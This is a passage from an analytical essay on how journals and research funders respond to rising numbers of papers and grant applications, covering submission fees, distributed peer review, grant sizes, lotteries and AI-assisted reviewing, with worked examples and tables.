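A fee can replace the effort that used to discourage extra submissions. If the imaginary journal charges a fee worth 10 weeks' pay, a paper again requires the equivalent of 20 weeks' work from its author, and nobody writes a second. Authors gain nothing, because the fee equals the value of the time they save. But the gain survives as the journal's fee income, worth 1,000 weeks' pay, which it can use to pay referees or return to the research community.

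No journal could charge ten weeks' pay, and a small fee would achieve much less. If a place is worth 100 weeks of work, a fee of one day's pay deters only authors who rate their chances below about one in 500. Someone who can produce a paper in an afternoon and gives it a 1 per cent chance of acceptance would still submit it. A modest fee may keep out hopeless papers and help pay for reviewing, but it will not stop researchers competing by submitting more papers.

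A large fee would also favor wealthier authors. An author who earns half as much as the others would have to work 20 weeks to pay it, so submitting a paper would take 30 weeks of work in total, for a chance worth 20 weeks. That author would stay out even with a paper as good as everyone else's. Munger suggests targeted exemptions. These would need a limit, because exempt authors would have the same reason to write a second paper as they had without the fee.

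A journal could combine the two by making everyone's first paper each year free and charging heavily for the rest. In the example, a fee worth 10 weeks' pay on the second paper is enough to stop people writing one. Each author then submits one paper, pays nothing and keeps the 10 weeks. Unlike a strict cap, this would still let an author with an outstanding second paper submit it. Authors could avoid the fee by putting a colleague's name on a paper to use that colleague's free submission, so the journal would need a rule about who counts as an author.

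Funders can also require applicants to review proposals. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British public research funder, plans to make more use of distributed peer review, in which the applicants to a call review each other's proposals. This is one of eight measures that UKRI adopted from October 2026 to speed up decisions and respond to AI. The supply of reviewers then grows with the number of applications, and the requirement is the same for rich and poor applicants. Applicants may mark down their rivals, so the funder has to keep them from reviewing proposals that compete directly with their own.

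### More places, or smaller ones

Adding places helps authors only modestly in the journal example, and demand can grow faster than places. The Swiss foundation spent 743 million francs on its main grant scheme in 2025, up from 685 million in 2024, but approved only 30 per cent of applications, down from 36 per cent, according to the SNSF's *Annual report 2025*. If the average grant stayed the same size, applications must have grown by about 30 per cent. Applications to the European Research Council have risen even more steeply. Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026) reports 7,710 applications for up to 373 grants, against 4,807 applications the year before, which would cut the success rate from 8.8 to about 4.8 per cent. AI is only part of the reason, because the council also opened the scheme to people 0 to 10 years after their PhD, instead of 2 to 7.

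An extra grant pays for research however many other grants there are, but an extra journal place is worth less than the existing ones were, because readers' attention doesn't grow with the number of places. If the imaginary journal doubles its places to 200 and total attention stays the same, each place is worth 50 instead of 100, and authors spend 89 per cent of the total value instead of 95. Extra places therefore help authors a little even when they add no total value, because competition is less fierce for many small prizes than for a few large ones.

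| Places | Value of each | Authors who write a paper | Share of the prizes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 50 | 97% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 95% |
| 200 | 50 | 200 | 89% |
| 400 | 25 | 400 | 77% |

UKRI is moving the other way, planning larger and longer grants for research on government priorities, partly to reduce the burden on applicants. In this example, halving the number of prizes and doubling their value halves the number of applicants, but each works about twice as hard, so total effort rises slightly. Salmon also notes that larger grants raise the stakes of each application. UKRI may still save reviewers' time, since they would have fewer proposals to read.

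Splitting the money, as in the last row, has the same effect on effort as drawing 100 winners from the best 400, and winners have the same average ability. It involves no luck, so it may be easier to defend in public than a lottery. But some research is impossible on a quarter of the budget, whereas a draw funds its winners in full. The head of the British Academy told a conference that bigger is not always better in the humanities and social sciences.

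### AI in review

Higher standards and more submissions both take up reviewers' time, and AI could save some of it. In *Fighting Fire with Fire*, Bhargava, Bana and colleagues (2026) use a standard queueing formula in which a journal's response time is proportional to 1/(capacity − submissions). Their own journal, *Management Science*, received 22 per cent more submissions in 2025 than in 2024. By the formula, a journal already working at 80 per cent of its capacity would take about eight times as long to respond after such a rise, unless it reviewed each paper less thoroughly.

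They propose that the journal run its own AI reviewer on every submission. The author then either withdraws the paper or writes a short reply, which goes to human reviewers along with the paper and the AI review. The AI checks things like methods, clarity and reporting, which leaves the human reviewers more time to judge whether the paper matters. It doesn't recommend acceptance or rejection.

In their model, each reviewer estimates a paper's quality with some error, which shrinks with time spent. Reviewers who see the AI review give it a weight of ω and their own judgement the rest. With m reviewers,

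error variance = ω² × (AI's error variance) + (1 − ω)² × (one reviewer's error variance) / m

Adding reviewers shrinks only the second term, because they all read the same AI review and share its mistakes. In Bhargava and colleagues' main example, the AI is less accurate than any single reviewer and gets a weight of 0.2. Two reviewers with AI do slightly better than three without it, for the same total time. The last two rows of the table below apply their formula to three reviewers with AI.

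| Panel | Total reviewing time | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers without AI | 3.6 | 0.476 |
| Two reviewers with AI | 3.6 | 0.463 |
| Three reviewers with AI | 3.6 | 0.385 |
| Three reviewers with AI, less time each | 2.3 | 0.476 |

Bhargava and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to giving two reviewers more time each, but by their own formula, keeping the third reviewer works much better. Three reviewers with AI match the accuracy of three without it in 36 per cent less time, while two with AI would save only 9 per cent. The formula leaves out the time each reviewer needs to read the whole paper before saying anything useful, which is the practical argument for using two.

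The benefit also depends on reviewers trusting the AI the right amount. In the example, two reviewers with AI beat three without it only if they give the AI a weight between about 0.15 and 0.31. At a weight of 0.5, the error variance would be 0.65. Bhargava and colleagues cite experiments in which people often adopted wrong advice from an AI on tasks they could do perfectly alone, and an AI with a journal's authority behind it may be even harder to contradict. They reply that reviewers already use AI privately, so their mistakes may already be correlated in ways nobody can measure. A journal could withhold its AI review from randomly chosen reviewers and compare the results.

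Authors may also tailor their papers to the AI reviewer. In another study that Bhargava and colleagues cite, having a language model rewrite a paper raised its AI review scores through changes in style, not substance. They therefore lean towards keeping authors from using the AI reviewer before they submit.

A funder that lets AI decide alone faces a different objection. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had rejected half the applications to a cybersecurity call before any person saw them. After a backlash, CRANE, the body behind the call, agreed to reassess them all, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). UKRI itself is starting with a trial that compares what AI would have concluded on past applications with what people decided. By contrast,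 rejected applicants to the British Academy seem to accept the result more readily since it introduced a lottery in which a person has read every application, its chief executive told Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025).

The editors who met in Florence would also keep people in charge of reviewing, with AI limited to tasks such as checking that code reproduces a paper's results. They would let authors use AI freely. Munger argues that a ban on authors' use of AI cannot last, because each author gains by breaking it and detection is unreliable. A ban on plagiarism holds because a copied passage is clear proof. NIH refuses applications that AI has substantially developed. If Munger is right, honest researchers will lose most from this rule.

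Munger's alternative is to give reviewing more money and prestige. This would raise the cost of evaluation, but it might reduce competition. In the raffle with free entry, contestants did better when outside work was better rewarded, because fewer of them entered. If universities rewarded a year of careful reviewing as they now reward a paper, some researchers would spend the time that AI saves them on reviewing instead of writing more papers.
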